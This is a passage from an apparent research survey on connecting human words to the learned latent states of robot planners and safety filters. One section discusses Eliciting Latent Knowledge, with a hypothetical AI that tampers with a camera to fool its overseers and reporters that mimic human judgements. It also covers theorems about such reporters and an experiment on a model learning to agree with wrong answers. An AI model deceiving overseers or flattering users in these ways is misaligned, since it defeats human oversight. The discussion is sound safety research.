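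Editing a translation and seeing whether the model's outputs change is a more direct way to check whether the translation reflects what the model is computing. Anthropic's researchers did this with a similar translator for the internal states of language models, and the outputs changed, according to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. This is causal evidence, but only for particular examples, and the translations sometimes contained false claims.

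Somniloquy can also turn a sentence, such as "go to the red key", into a goal. While the agent practises inside the world model, it receives a reward at the first step where the translation of its plan so far contains that sentence. Barker and Leonetti tested four such goals in a small grid world. For each goal, the agent reached 100% success in the real environment after 100 training updates, as did a version trained with the true reward.

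The user has to phrase the goal exactly as the narrator would. The narrator also limits what a translated plan can show. If the narrator never mentioned tea during training, Somniloquy's translated plan can't show the cook that the robot is about to spill some.

### What a person would say, and what is true

All these methods assume that the classifier or translator learns the fact the user had in mind. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it might instead learn to predict what a person would say after looking at the same evidence.

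"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI's internal state may contain information about these changes, since the AI would have to predict how tampering affects the video. Its developers therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions about the diamond from that internal state, using cases that people can judge correctly.

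At least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in those cases. A direct translator reports what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

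In the kitchen, the cook might label photographs "burner lit" or "not lit". If a pan hides the flame in some of them and the cook labels those "not lit", the classifier learns to detect a visible flame. If the flame is visible in every photograph of a lit burner, the labels fit "the burner is on" and "the flame is visible" equally well, and the classifier may learn the wrong one. A plan that slides a pan in front of the flame would then satisfy the constraint just as well as a plan that moves the cup. Search makes this labelling error more dangerous because the planner looks for any state that the classifier accepts.

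The severity of the problem depends on what the latent state contains. Latplan encodes a single photograph, so its code can't record a flame that the photograph doesn't show, and better labels wouldn't help. Dreamer also keeps a memory of earlier observations and actions, so its state could record that the robot turned the burner on. Some systems use sensors whose raw measurements people can't interpret. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone with a laser scanner.

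The experiments with *Bridging the Gap* and Somniloquy don't test this objection. In both, programs with access to the game or simulator produced the labels, so nobody had to judge by eye. Training the classifiers in a simulator, where the true answers are available, might also partly address the objection. The simulator would have to include situations that mislead people, such as a flame behind a pan.

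Christiano and colleagues consider a similar remedy, in which the person who set up a situation also labels it. A cook who has just lit the burner knows it is on, even if the photograph doesn't show it. This would probably be enough for a kitchen, but they worry about AI systems that exploit facts no person knows. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would still match all the operator's labels, but it would miss tampering that depends on unknown physics. They also consider using AI assistants to improve the labellers' understanding, but object that training a neural network may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow.

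They claim only that nothing in these proposals prevents training from producing a human simulator. Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into two theorems. In the first, the evaluator who grades the answers makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern. Any agent that performs optimally under that grading then learns to reproduce the evaluator's judgements instead of giving its own best guess. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Training may then produce either an honest agent or a simulator, unless something besides performance favours the honest one.

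The second theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine how an agent reaches its answers. Classifiers trained on a model's internal states might help, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that such classifiers generalised reasonably well in language models with limited supervision. The hard cases are still the questions whose answers people can't check. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true when the agent's latent states are unnamed.

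Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy on a language model in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. During training, they told the model how easily its evaluator could be swayed, and afterwards they told it that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all. The model judged a user's answers to one-digit additions, and the training reward often favoured agreeing with wrong ones. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. However, the result was unstable, and three of the nine training runs did not overcome the model's tendency to agree.

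The test was also fairly easy. The less gullible evaluators in the training data already gave higher rewards for correcting the user than for agreeing, so the model only had to extend that pattern. Harris and colleagues also knew exactly how gullible each evaluator was, because they had set the rewards. To use the method in the kitchen, the cook would have to know which photographs were likely to mislead.

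## Fixing or proposing the words before learning

A word attached after learning has to fit a code that wasn't designed for it. A system can avoid this by starting from the words and learning to recognise, for example, "cup on stove" in an image, instead of learning a symbol like z3 that a person then has to interpret.

### The case for starting with names

Taken strictly, this view requires every proposition in a planner to have a name. It appeals mainly because users can type goals and constraints directly, as the cook did with hand-written PDDL. People can also read the learned action model and correct it. A cook would notice if the robot's description of lifting a cup didn't require an empty gripper, which nobody would notice if the action were called a1 and the missing precondition z36. Migimatsu and Bohg (2021), in *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, similarly argue that because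 people can't easily interpret the symbols robots learn for themselves, it is difficult to guarantee that a robot using them will behave correctly over a long task.

A named predicate also keeps its meaning after retraining, unlike an unnamed symbol such as z3. A retrained classifier for on(cup, stove) still has to recognise cups on stoves, and anyone can use a few photographs to check whether it does.

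The drawback is that someone or something has to supply the words, and the system has to connect each one to images. In existing methods, a person writes the vocabulary in advance or teaches it in conversation, or a vision-language model proposes it.

### A person writes the vocabulary

People can connect words to images by labelling pictures by hand, but the number of facts to label grows quickly with the number of predicates and objects. Migimatsu and Bohg point out that 70 two-place predicates and 100 objects allow 70 × 100 × 99 = 693,000 propositions.

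They label actions instead. Someone writes down once what each kind of action requires and changes, and this description then supplies the labels for every video of that action. If a person picks up a cup from a table, the hand must be empty and the cup on the table in the first frame. In the last frame, the cup must be in the hand and off the table. Facts that the description leaves out count as unknown and don't affect training. When an action can end in several ways, the method keeps only the facts that all the endings share. If put-down may leave the cup on either the stove or the table, the last frame gets the label "not holding" but no label for either place.

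Migimatsu and Bohg wrote 35 predicates and defined 172 actions for a large collection of videos of people handling everyday objects. They estimate that an expert could label about 133,000 videos this way in four working days, while producing the same labels by hand would take 690 days. The resulting classifiers let a real robot check whether each step of its plan had worked.

This method needs a complete action model before learning starts. Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, learn the action model too. "Unsupervised" here means that the system doesn't see which actions occurred. It still receives:

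- the name of every predicate, and the types of object it applies to
- the name of every kind of action, and the types of object it involves
- the list of objects in each sequence
- a complete symbolic description of the first and last states of each sequence
- an image of every state in between.

In their shortest sequences, which have three actions and therefore four states, half of the states come already described in words.

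From this, neural networks learn to predict the facts in each image, the action at each step, and the preconditions and effects of each action. Without further correction, the networks can settle on predictions that are consistent but wrong. Xi and colleagues therefore run an optimisation program on every pass through the training data after the first 50. It takes three or four sequences and finds the states, actions and action model that obey the rules of planning exactly while staying as close as possible to the networks' predictions. The networks then train on these corrected answers.

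The system recovered the action model without error in all six test settings, which included Blocksworld, Logistics and an 8-puzzle. It correctly classified at least 97.8% of individual facts and between 81% and 100% of actions. In Logistics and the 8-puzzle, the networks learned the right model even without the corrections.

The "without error" result allows for swapped action names. The system treats these names as arbitrary symbols, and in Blocksworld both pickup and putdown take a single block, so it may learn how to pick up a block but label the description "putdown". Xi and colleagues try all such swaps and score the best match. Predicate names are less likely to be swapped, because the described first and last states tie each one to particular facts. Unlike Latplan, the system lets a user write a goal in the predicates for a different set of blocks, without needing a picture.

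### A person teaches it in conversation

Writing predicates takes some training. *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lets people without that training teach a robot while it works. The robot starts with no predicates. A person sets a goal, such as stacking a red block on a coaster, and explains the robot's mistakes in ordinary sentences.

Suppose the robot proposes to pick up the coaster, and the person replies that it is too large to grasp. From this reply, the language model GPT-4 extracts a new predicate called obj_graspable, the rule that an object must be graspable before the robot picks it up, and the fact that the coaster isn't graspable. GPT-4 then writes a short Python function that computes the predicate from perception data, such as the box an object detector draws around each object. Whenever the function's output conflicts with something the person has said, GPT-4 revises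 the function.

In the hardest tests, with more objects and new goals, the robot succeeded in 73% of simulated tasks and 40% of real ones. Han and colleagues note that earlier methods designed to learn predicates from fewer labels still needed at least 500 to 1,000 labels per predicate.

A user who wonders what obj_graspable means can read its code, which isn't possible with a neural-network classifier. But the code can use only what the perception functions return, so if they return only boxes and object categories, no Python function can distinguish a full cup from an empty one.

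### A vision-language model proposes it

Vision-language models can do this without a teacher because they can both suggest words for a scene and judge whether a word applies to it. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built pix2pred on this idea in *From Pixels to Predicates*. It learns from a few demonstrations, which in its real-world tests were first-person videos of people doing chores.

The model takes the images from a demonstration, along with the names of the actions and objects, and lists every fact that might matter. It is also prompted to include synonyms and antonyms, so a burger-making task produces cooked, grilled, raw and uncooked. This usually gives more than 100 predicates. The model then labels each one true, false or unknown in every image.

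Learning an action model from all of these fails completely, so pix2pred selects a few. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the predicate that most improves a planning score, until the improvement is too small. If the model labels "touching" more reliably than "next to", the selection tends to keep "touching". To tolerate labelling mistakes, pix2pred accepts a fact as a precondition if it was true in at least 80% of the relevant examples, and discards action descriptions that cover less than 5% of the data for an action.

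Athalye and colleagues tested the system on a Spot robot with new objects, new rooms and new goals. It produced a correct plan in all 15 trials of a table-cleaning task after six demonstrations, and in 10 of 15 trials of a juice-making task after ten. A vision-language model that planned directly from the images, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, produced correct plans in 11 and 5 trials, respectively.

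In pix2pred, a person still supplies the predicates used to state goals, such as WipedOffTable. The system invents only the other predicates that the planner needs to reach those goals, such as whether an object is an eraser.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts without any predicates. The robot tries out its skills, and the system seeks a new predicate only when its current model can't explain what happened. Suppose the robot lifts a cup, then fails to lift another because it is already holding a spoon. If the model predicts success in both cases, it is missing a relevant fact. SkillWrapper then prompts GPT-5 with both cases to propose a predicate that separates them, such as "the gripper is empty". It does the same when a success and a failure appear to have changed the same facts. It keeps a proposed predicate only if the predicate helps to explain all the data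 so far.

The table gives results from a simulated kitchen. The last column is the share of impossible tasks for which the system correctly returned no plan.

| Source of the predicates | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, with hand-written actions | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| The simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
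| GPT-5, asked for predicates in batches | 23% | 2% | 63% |

GPT-5 proposed the words in both the second and last rows, so the gain comes from asking it at the right moment about the right pair of cases. SkillWrapper did better on hard tasks than the simulator's predicates, even though those predicates could describe every state and their truth values were always correct. A vocabulary can therefore describe every state and still be poor for predicting what actions will do.

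Other systems differ in what the words describe and when the robot learns them. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) invents predicates while the robot is acting. In five simulated settings, it generalised better to unfamiliar tasks than planning directly with a vision-language model. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds processes that continue without the robot, such as a jug filling under a running tap. Each process has a condition, an effect and a range of likely delays. In one example, the robot first spills water, then learns how the jug fills and turns the tap off in time. A robot cook would need to learn such processes to follow a rule against boiling over, since the pot boils after the robot has finished acting.

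### From a proposed word to a plan

UniPred, a system described in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), allows a direct comparison with unnamed features. A person supplies the robot's actions, the goal predicates, and any predicates that never change during a task, such as an object's colour. UniPred also receives demonstrations, about 20 for each real-world task.

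A language model first proposes predicates and guesses how each action affects them. With the kitchen's three actions in the order lift, put down, light, the pattern for holding(cup) is (1, −1, 0), because lifting the cup makes the predicate true, putting the cup down makes it false, and lighting the stove does not change it.

UniPred then trains a small neural network to find a feature of the images that follows this pattern. If t is the entry for an action, the network should output

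(1 − t)/2 before the action and (1 + t)/2 after it.

For lifting, t = 1, so the targets are 0 and 1; for putting down, they are 1 and 0. Where t = 0, training penalises any change in the output. Nobody has to label images as "holding" or "not holding".

A wrong guess produces contradictory targets, which keep the loss high. Suppose the language model proposes (1, 1, 0), so that putting down also makes the predicate true. The image taken between lifting and putting down then has a target of 1, because it comes after a lift, and also 0, because it comes before a put-down. The network's best output is 0.5, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, for each target. UniPred typically accepts a predicate only if its loss is below 0.005, so it rejects this one. It converts the loss to a score from 0 to 100 and returns the score to the language model, which proposes another pattern.

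UniPred selects the accepted predicates that help a planner reproduce the demonstrated plans with little search. It also considers combinations of predicates, such as "no toy is on the table", which must hold before the robot wipes the table. It recalculates these combinations after every planned step, because no single action always makes them true. An action's preconditions come from the facts that held each time it succeeded.

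When the robot faces a new task, an object detector finds the objects in the camera image and the trained networks predict which predicates are true. A standard planner then searches for a plan. After each action, the robot takes another image and replans if something went wrong.

The table shows success on test tasks and total learning time, compared with IVNTR, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. IVNTR trains its predicates in the same way but searches the possible effect patterns without a language model, so its invented predicates have no human meaning attached.

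| Simulated task | UniPred | IVNTR |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2%, 20 minutes | 94.0%, 85 minutes |
| Blocks | 81.6%, 68 minutes | 73.2%, 216 minutes |
| Tools | 100%, 196 minutes | 100%, 753 minutes |
| Average | 92.3%, 95 minutes | 89.1%, 351 minutes |

Wang and colleagues also hid the names of the actions and known predicates from the language model. Average success hardly changed, at 91.9%, but learning took 310 minutes, so the names account for most of the time saved. On the real table-cleaning images, UniPred planned correctly in 92% of test trials, while IVNTR reached 90% once it could use the same kind of combined predicates.

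Unnamed features can therefore work about as well as named ones for a planner. Any argument for names has to be that they help people, and UniPred doesn't fully provide that help. One of its conditions for wiping the table is that P_toy_table_0 is false for every toy. A reader can only guess that this predicate means "on the table", because it applies to a toy and a table and becomes false when the robot picks the toy up.

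### Words from manuals and language models

Written instructions are another source of vocabulary. Framer (2017) turned written descriptions of activities into sequences of named actions and derived a PDDL model from those sequences. In 2020, cEASDRL used reinforcement learning to extract action sequences from process manuals. Language models can now write the whole PDDL file in one step.

Wang and colleagues tried this in their Blocks task, where GPT-4o completed a partly written PDDL file. The robot then solved 63.6% of the test tasks, compared with 81.6% when UniPred used the model's proposals only as starting points. The files were usually valid PDDL but often omitted important preconditions or effects. In a related test, using the first completion without refinement gave an average success rate of 25% across four tasks, compared with 94% for the full method. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and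 current models would probably omit less.

Success rates can also overstate how good such a file is. If it omits an effect that none of the test tasks depends on, the robot still solves every task. For example, if the file omits that tilting a full cup spills it, the error won't show up until a task requires carrying a full cup.

A text-based model also has no connection to images. Migimatsu and Bohg's method could provide one, since it needs only a list of preconditions and effects to label videos. But any mistake in the text-based model would then become a mistake in the labels, and the classifiers would learn it.

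### A name and the classifier behind it

A predicate's name describes what a person or language model meant it to detect. The classifier determines what it actually detects, and a classifier can meet its training objective perfectly while detecting something else.

Lifting a cup also closes the gripper and takes the cup off every surface, and putting it down reverses both. If every demonstration involves only the cup, a network that detects a closed gripper therefore fits the effect pattern (1, −1, 0) for holding(cup) exactly as well as one that detects a held cup. When the robot later picks up a spoon, the planner wrongly treats the cup as held. The same kind of labelling error can occur when people attach words after learning, but it is easier to overlook here. Users know that an unnamed symbol such as z3 needs investigating, but they may assume that somebody has already checked one named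 holding(cup).

A model can fit all of the robot's experience even if its predicates don't track what their names say. Yang and colleagues prove that once SkillWrapper has resolved every conflict in its data, its model correctly separates all the successes and failures the robot has seen. They note that this result doesn't require GPT-5's judgements about the predicates to be correct. A predicate called "gripper is empty" could therefore help the model separate them while tracking something other than whether the gripper is empty.

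When a vision-language model evaluates a predicate by its name, as in pix2pred, the name does influence the answer. The question is then how often the answer is right. Athalye and colleagues traced every failure in their real-world tests to the model misjudging a predicate. Wang and colleagues found much the same when they ran pix2pred on their own cluttered scenes, where it couldn't propose all the necessary predicates without carefully written prompts. They supplied the right vocabulary, and then some correct truth values as well, notably for whether the robot was near the box:

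| System | Table cleaning, test success | Cluttered retrieval, test success |
|---|---|---|
| pix2pred with the correct predicates | 33% | 18% |
| pix2pred with the correct predicates and some correct truth values | 73% | 87% |
| UniPred | 92% | 98% |

A competitor ran these tests of pix2pred, again using GPT-4o. Still, the jump between the first two rows is large, even though both use the same words.

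If the vision-language model outputs "unknown", pix2pred records "false". This is reasonable for a precondition such as "gripper is empty", because the planner then won't rely on it, but it is a bad default for a prohibition. If a pan hides the burner, burner_lit becomes false, and a rule against having the cup on a lit burner appears to be satisfied.

Naming a predicate before learning it at least lets people test whether the learned classifier matches the name. Wang and colleagues did this for two predicates, taking 100 real photographs with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds for each. With extra training images generated from the original demonstrations, the classifier for InBox was right 97% of the time and the one for HandEmpty 88%. Nobody could run this test on an unnamed symbol such as z3 without first deciding what it should mean. The result covers only the situations in the photographs,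 so if a classifier for "cup on stove" fails on the back burner, a tester who doesn't think to photograph a cup there won't discover it.

An easier check is to compare the labels for related words. If a system labels the same patty both raw and cooked, at least one label is wrong, and the system can detect this without a person. Pix2pred's long list of synonyms and antonyms would suit this check, although its selection step discards most of them. The check would miss errors that affect both words together, which are likely when the same model judges both from the same obscured image.

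### What the vocabulary leaves out

A predicate can also be missing. Pix2pred fails if the vision-language model never proposes a predicate the planner needs. UniPred couldn't solve the Satellites task when Wang and colleagues allowed it too few predicates, and needed about four to succeed reliably. These failures are at least visible, because the robot can't do its job.

A missing word that matters only to the user is harder to notice. The systems would probably learn the words in the cook's original rule, because on(cup, stove) determines whether the robot can lift the cup from the stove, and lit(stove) determines whether it can light the burner. They might not learn a word for the tea, as with Bonet and Geffner's method, because the tea affects none of the robot's three actions. SkillWrapper would never encounter a success and a failure that differed because of the tea, so nothing would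 prompt it to request the word. Pix2pred might propose "full", but its selection step would discard the word as useless for planning. In UniPred, the word's effect pattern would be (0, 0, 0), which a network that always outputs "false" fits perfectly. A rule about full cups would therefore have nothing to refer to, even though each system had learned everything it needed for its tasks.

The experiments with these systems measure how well the robot reaches goals, so they wouldn't reveal this problem. The problem follows from a sensible design choice. A planner works faster with a few relevant facts, and these systems treat a fact as relevant if it helps them predict actions or find plans.

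A user can fix the omission by adding the missing word. With pix2pred, a user could add "full" to the initial predicates, have the vision-language model relabel the stored demonstrations, and relearn the action model. InterPreT lets users introduce new words in conversation. The user still has to notice that the word is missing.

Another option is to drop the strict rule and keep some unnamed propositions beside the named ones. If an autoencoder has recorded the tea, someone could still attach the word "full" later. Unnamed features may also capture useful distinctions that people have no word for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that because UniPred relies on human demonstrations and pretrained models, it is limited to abstractions that reflect what people already know. They would like future systems to find ones that people wouldn't have thought of.

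## Whether the learned state keeps the distinction a user cares about

If the encoder turns photographs of a full cup and an empty one into the same latent state, no picture, example or word can make the planner apply a rule to only the full one. All four approaches assume that the encoder keeps every distinction the user cares about, but recent experiments show that it can lose some.

### Situations that share a latent state

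The fiber of a latent state is the set of real situations that the encoder maps to it. A large fiber is often useful. Asai and colleagues want similar images of "the same world state" to share a code, since otherwise every flicker of the kitchen light could put the robot in a new state. One fiber might hold every view of an empty cup on the table with the burner off. A fiber causes trouble only if it includes situations that the user would treat differently.

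Mootz and colleagues call a fiber contaminated for an action if the action is safe in one of its situations and unsafe in another. Tipping the cup over, for example, is harmless if the cup is empty and makes a mess if it is full. They prove that a filter that reads only the latent state and the proposed action must make a mistake on such a fiber. Let o(s) be what the sensors record in situation s, f the encoder, and r a filter that accepts or refuses action a. If situations s₁ and s₂ lie on the same fiber, then

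f(o(s₁)) = f(o(s₂)), and therefore r(f(o(s₁)), a) = r(f(o(s₂)), a).

The filter receives the same input in s₁ and s₂, so it gives the same answer in both. If a is safe in s₁ and unsafe in s₂, one of those answers is wrong. The proof does not depend on how r works, so it applies to a safety value function, a perfectly trained classifier and a rule written in words.

Watching the latent state over time doesn't always help either. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system with two quantities and an encoder that keeps only the first. In two runs, the first quantity stays at zero. The second also stays at zero in one run, but in the other it grows without limit and makes the situation increasingly dangerous. The latent states and controls are identical in both runs, so a user can't tell the runs apart even from the full history of both. The model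 also predicts every latent state perfectly, so a monitor that looks for prediction errors finds none.

A learned latent state can cover two situations that the user wants to tell apart for either of two reasons. The first is that the sensors can't distinguish them. If o(s₁) = o(s₂), every encoder must give both situations the same latent state. For example, a photograph of a cup with an opaque lid doesn't show whether there is tea inside, and only another sensor or some record of who filled the cup would help. The second is that the encoder drops the distinction. If the tea is visible in the photograph but the latent state doesn't record it, a different encoder could recover it.

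### What the sensors never recorded

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested the first cause on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. Wax looks different once it has melted, but its temperature is hard to judge from a colour image. The researchers trained one latent safety filter on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, which show temperature directly. They took the failure labels from the infrared readings, so bad labels can't explain the result.

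Left alone, the robot would keep the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. The filter with infrared did this in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to in 17 of its 20. The colour-only filter's world model had a memory of earlier images and actions, so it could in principle have estimated the temperature from how long the pan had been heating, but evidently it didn't do this well enough.

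Kim and his co-authors call this an estimation gap, meaning the observations don't show whether the robot is breaking the constraint now. In their simulation, a vehicle on a hot surface looks burnt only after it has driven off. The colour-only filter learned to hold the vehicle on the surface, where it kept overheating but no image showed the damage.

To measure the gap, they used mutual information, which is the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about a label Y:

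I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the entropy of the label "safe" or "unsafe", and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains after seeing the observation. Dividing their difference by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the observation gives no information about the label, to 1, when it determines the label. The remaining entropy is hard to compute, so Kim and his co-authors trained a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and used its prediction loss instead. The loss tends to overstate the remaining entropy, which makes the score a lower bound.

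| Wax test | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information score | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% |

Accuracy makes the colour images look much better than they are. If one image in ten is unsafe, a classifier that always outputs "safe" is 90% accurate, but its mutual information score is zero. The wax scores are rough because the researchers had 40 recordings for this test and kept only a tenth of them for the final evaluation. The test also uses the encoder's output, so a low score alone can't show whether the sensor or the encoder is at fault, though the physics here suggests it was mostly the sensor.

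The researchers then trained a third model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the model's mutual information score was still only 0.15, and the filter intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than the one with infrared input. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan keeps the wax from overheating, which is true at any temperature, but it still couldn't detect when lifting was necessary.

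### Failures that the model can see but not foresee

In the second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, and had to avoid spilling any. Colour images scored 0.962 on the mutual information test because spilled rice is easy to see, but they don't show whether the bottle contains rice before any spills. Kim and his co-authors call this a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

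A separate test compared the two models' predictions with the actual outcomes. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 98.2% for the model with colour alone and 98.5% for the model with colour and touch. But when the two disagreed, the model with touch was right about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers then used conformal calibration to set each filter's threshold, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. The table shows how often each filter allowed the robot to pour, over 50 trials with each kind of bottle:

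| Filter | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

A full bottle and an empty one look the same to the camera until rice comes out, so the colour-only filter treated them almost alike. Calibration kept spills close to the target by making this filter refuse 82% of the harmless pours. The filter with the touch sensor allowed more than three times as many pours from the empty bottle without causing more spills from the full one.

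### What the encoder dropped

The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its false alarms, shows the second cause. A planner steers a ball through a simulated U-shaped maze with one block in a random position. The encoder receives the ball's position and velocity and two camera images that show the block. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while it brakes afterwards.

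They compared three designs. In the first, a safety classifier reads the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. The second adds the labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels, and the filter uses that encoder instead.

To test whether each latent state records the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in a pair have the same ball, motion and proposed action, and differ only in the block's position, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state didn't distinguish the scenes in any pair. It refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116, so it made one mistake in every pair. With joint training, the filter distinguished the scenes in 10% of pairs. The separate encoder distinguished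 them in 86%.

The training objective is a more likely cause of the loss than a lack of space. The planner's latent state has 192 numbers, and the safety encoder used only 20 to keep the block. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) developed the world model that the maze study used. Their paper, *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, shows that a standard objective, which rewards predicting the next latent state and keeping the latent states spread out, can reach its minimum even if the encoder discards every part of a system that becomes unstable when left alone. The stable parts are enough to make perfect predictions and fill the latent space.

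Their remedy is to make the model reconstruct the robot's actions from the latent states before and after them. For linear systems, they prove that exact reconstruction preserves everything the actions can change within the chosen number of steps. The guarantee doesn't cover the block, because no push on the ball moves it. Nor does it cover the tea in a kitchen where none of the robot's actions fills or empties a cup.

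### Measuring the loss from recorded data

The scene pairs required a simulator in which the researchers could move the block and change nothing else. The researchers also propose a measure, the overlap, that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous. Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, which is a list of real numbers, so the method first groups similar states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

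Suppose the recordings fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 5 |

Of the 100 safe actions, 50 lie in cells B and C, so the overlap is 50%. Now consider a filter that makes one decision for each cell. To accept no hazard, it must refuse everything in B and C, including those 50 safe actions. It can accept everything in A, so it never has to refuse more. The same reasoning works for any number of cells. If cell j has aⱼ safe actions, the smallest possible share of refusals is

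(sum of aⱼ over cells with at least one hazard) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells),

which is the overlap.

The overlap depends on cell size, since one hazard in a large cell rules out many safe actions. Doubling the latent groups from 100 to 200 lowered the overlap from about 96% to 85% for the planner's latent state and from about 45% to 37% for the safety encoder. The measure is useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but it doesn't predict how often a real filter will reject an action, because a trained classifier takes the latent state itself as input and can classify states in the same cell differently.

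The table gives the overlap and the results for such classifiers, each calibrated to a 2% miss rate. The last row comes from a separate test in which the planner steered the ball under each filter. It covers the 109 episodes in which the block didn't cut the ball off from the goal.

| | Planner's latent state | Jointly trained | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
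| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The filter on the planner's latent state met its 2% target for the overall miss rate but still accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. If the block caused a tenth of all hazards, those misses would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate, and the filter could stay within its target by missing very few of the hazards that walls caused. In a kitchen, a filter could similarly meet its target by catching nearly all hazards involving cupboards while missing 15% of those involving a child.

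Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of all episodes and the block in 11%. With the safety encoder, these rates fell to 6% and 1%. The two weaker filters also prevented most collisions, but mainly by stopping the ball so often that it rarely reached the goal.

The refusal rates depend on the classifiers as well as the latent states. When the same kind of classifier received the block's exact position, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than with the safety encoder. In the planner test, the safety encoder also had a different classifier, trained together with it. The scene pairs are better evidence of what each encoder kept, although they come from one maze and one world model.

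### Kept, but without effect on the plan

*LeWorldModel* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. It reports that a decoder trained on the finished latent states could redraw the scene, and takes this as confirmation that the latent states retain sufficient information about the physical state. This is reasonable evidence for the scenes tested.

A fact that a decoder can recover may still hardly influence a planner that minimises the distance to a goal picture. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, the cup's position in centimetres times 0.01 and the room's brightness times 5. A decoder can recover the position exactly by multiplying the first number by 100. But a cup 10 centimetres from its goal position adds only 0.01 to the squared distance, while a brightness difference of 0.2 adds 1, so the planner will mostly choose actions that match the lighting.

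Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, also found that simple decoders could recover most of the relevant facts from LeWorldModel, but on a task with a cube, the correlation between latent distance and real distance was zero. Adding a training term that aligned the two distances improved planning on all five tasks. Making the facts easier to decode helped less consistently.

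In one failed run on a cube task, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, carried out two plans in the simulator and encoded the actual results. The first plan left the cube 10 centimetres from the goal, and the second left it 1.5 centimetres away. The encoder nevertheless placed the first result closer to the goal picture, with a score of 207 compared with 345 for the second, where lower means closer. The comparison didn't use the world model's predictions, so the error came from the encoder.

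A learned state can also fail to record whether a cup is upright. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, trained several models on images of a cup that a hard push could tip over permanently. Three standard training methods, including LeWorldModel's, mixed tipped cups with upright ones in the latent space. Across four simulated settings, LeWorldModel's distances were little better than chance at identifying changes that the robot couldn't undo. Hu's alternative learns from the order of events and places two states far apart if one never follows the other. It identified nearly all such changes without labels. The method suits irreversible changes, such as spilling tea, but it doesn't single out a hazard that the robot can easily undo, such as a cup on a lit burner.

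### What this means for the four approaches

When the user shows the goal, the planner accepts any situation that the encoder gives the same code as the goal picture. If the encoder drops the tea, an empty cup satisfies a picture of a full one. In the earlier example, the encoder recorded the tea, so the planner required an empty cup that the cook hadn't asked for. No fixed encoder suits both cooks who care about the tea and cooks who don't, unless the user can also specify which differences matter. But a user can test whether the encoder loses a distinction, without knowing what any bit means, by photographing a full cup and an empty one in the same place and comparing the codes. With Latplan, identical codes mean that the encoder has dropped the tea. With a world model, the difference between the two codes has to be large compared with the differences between unrelated scenes to show that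 the tea was kept.

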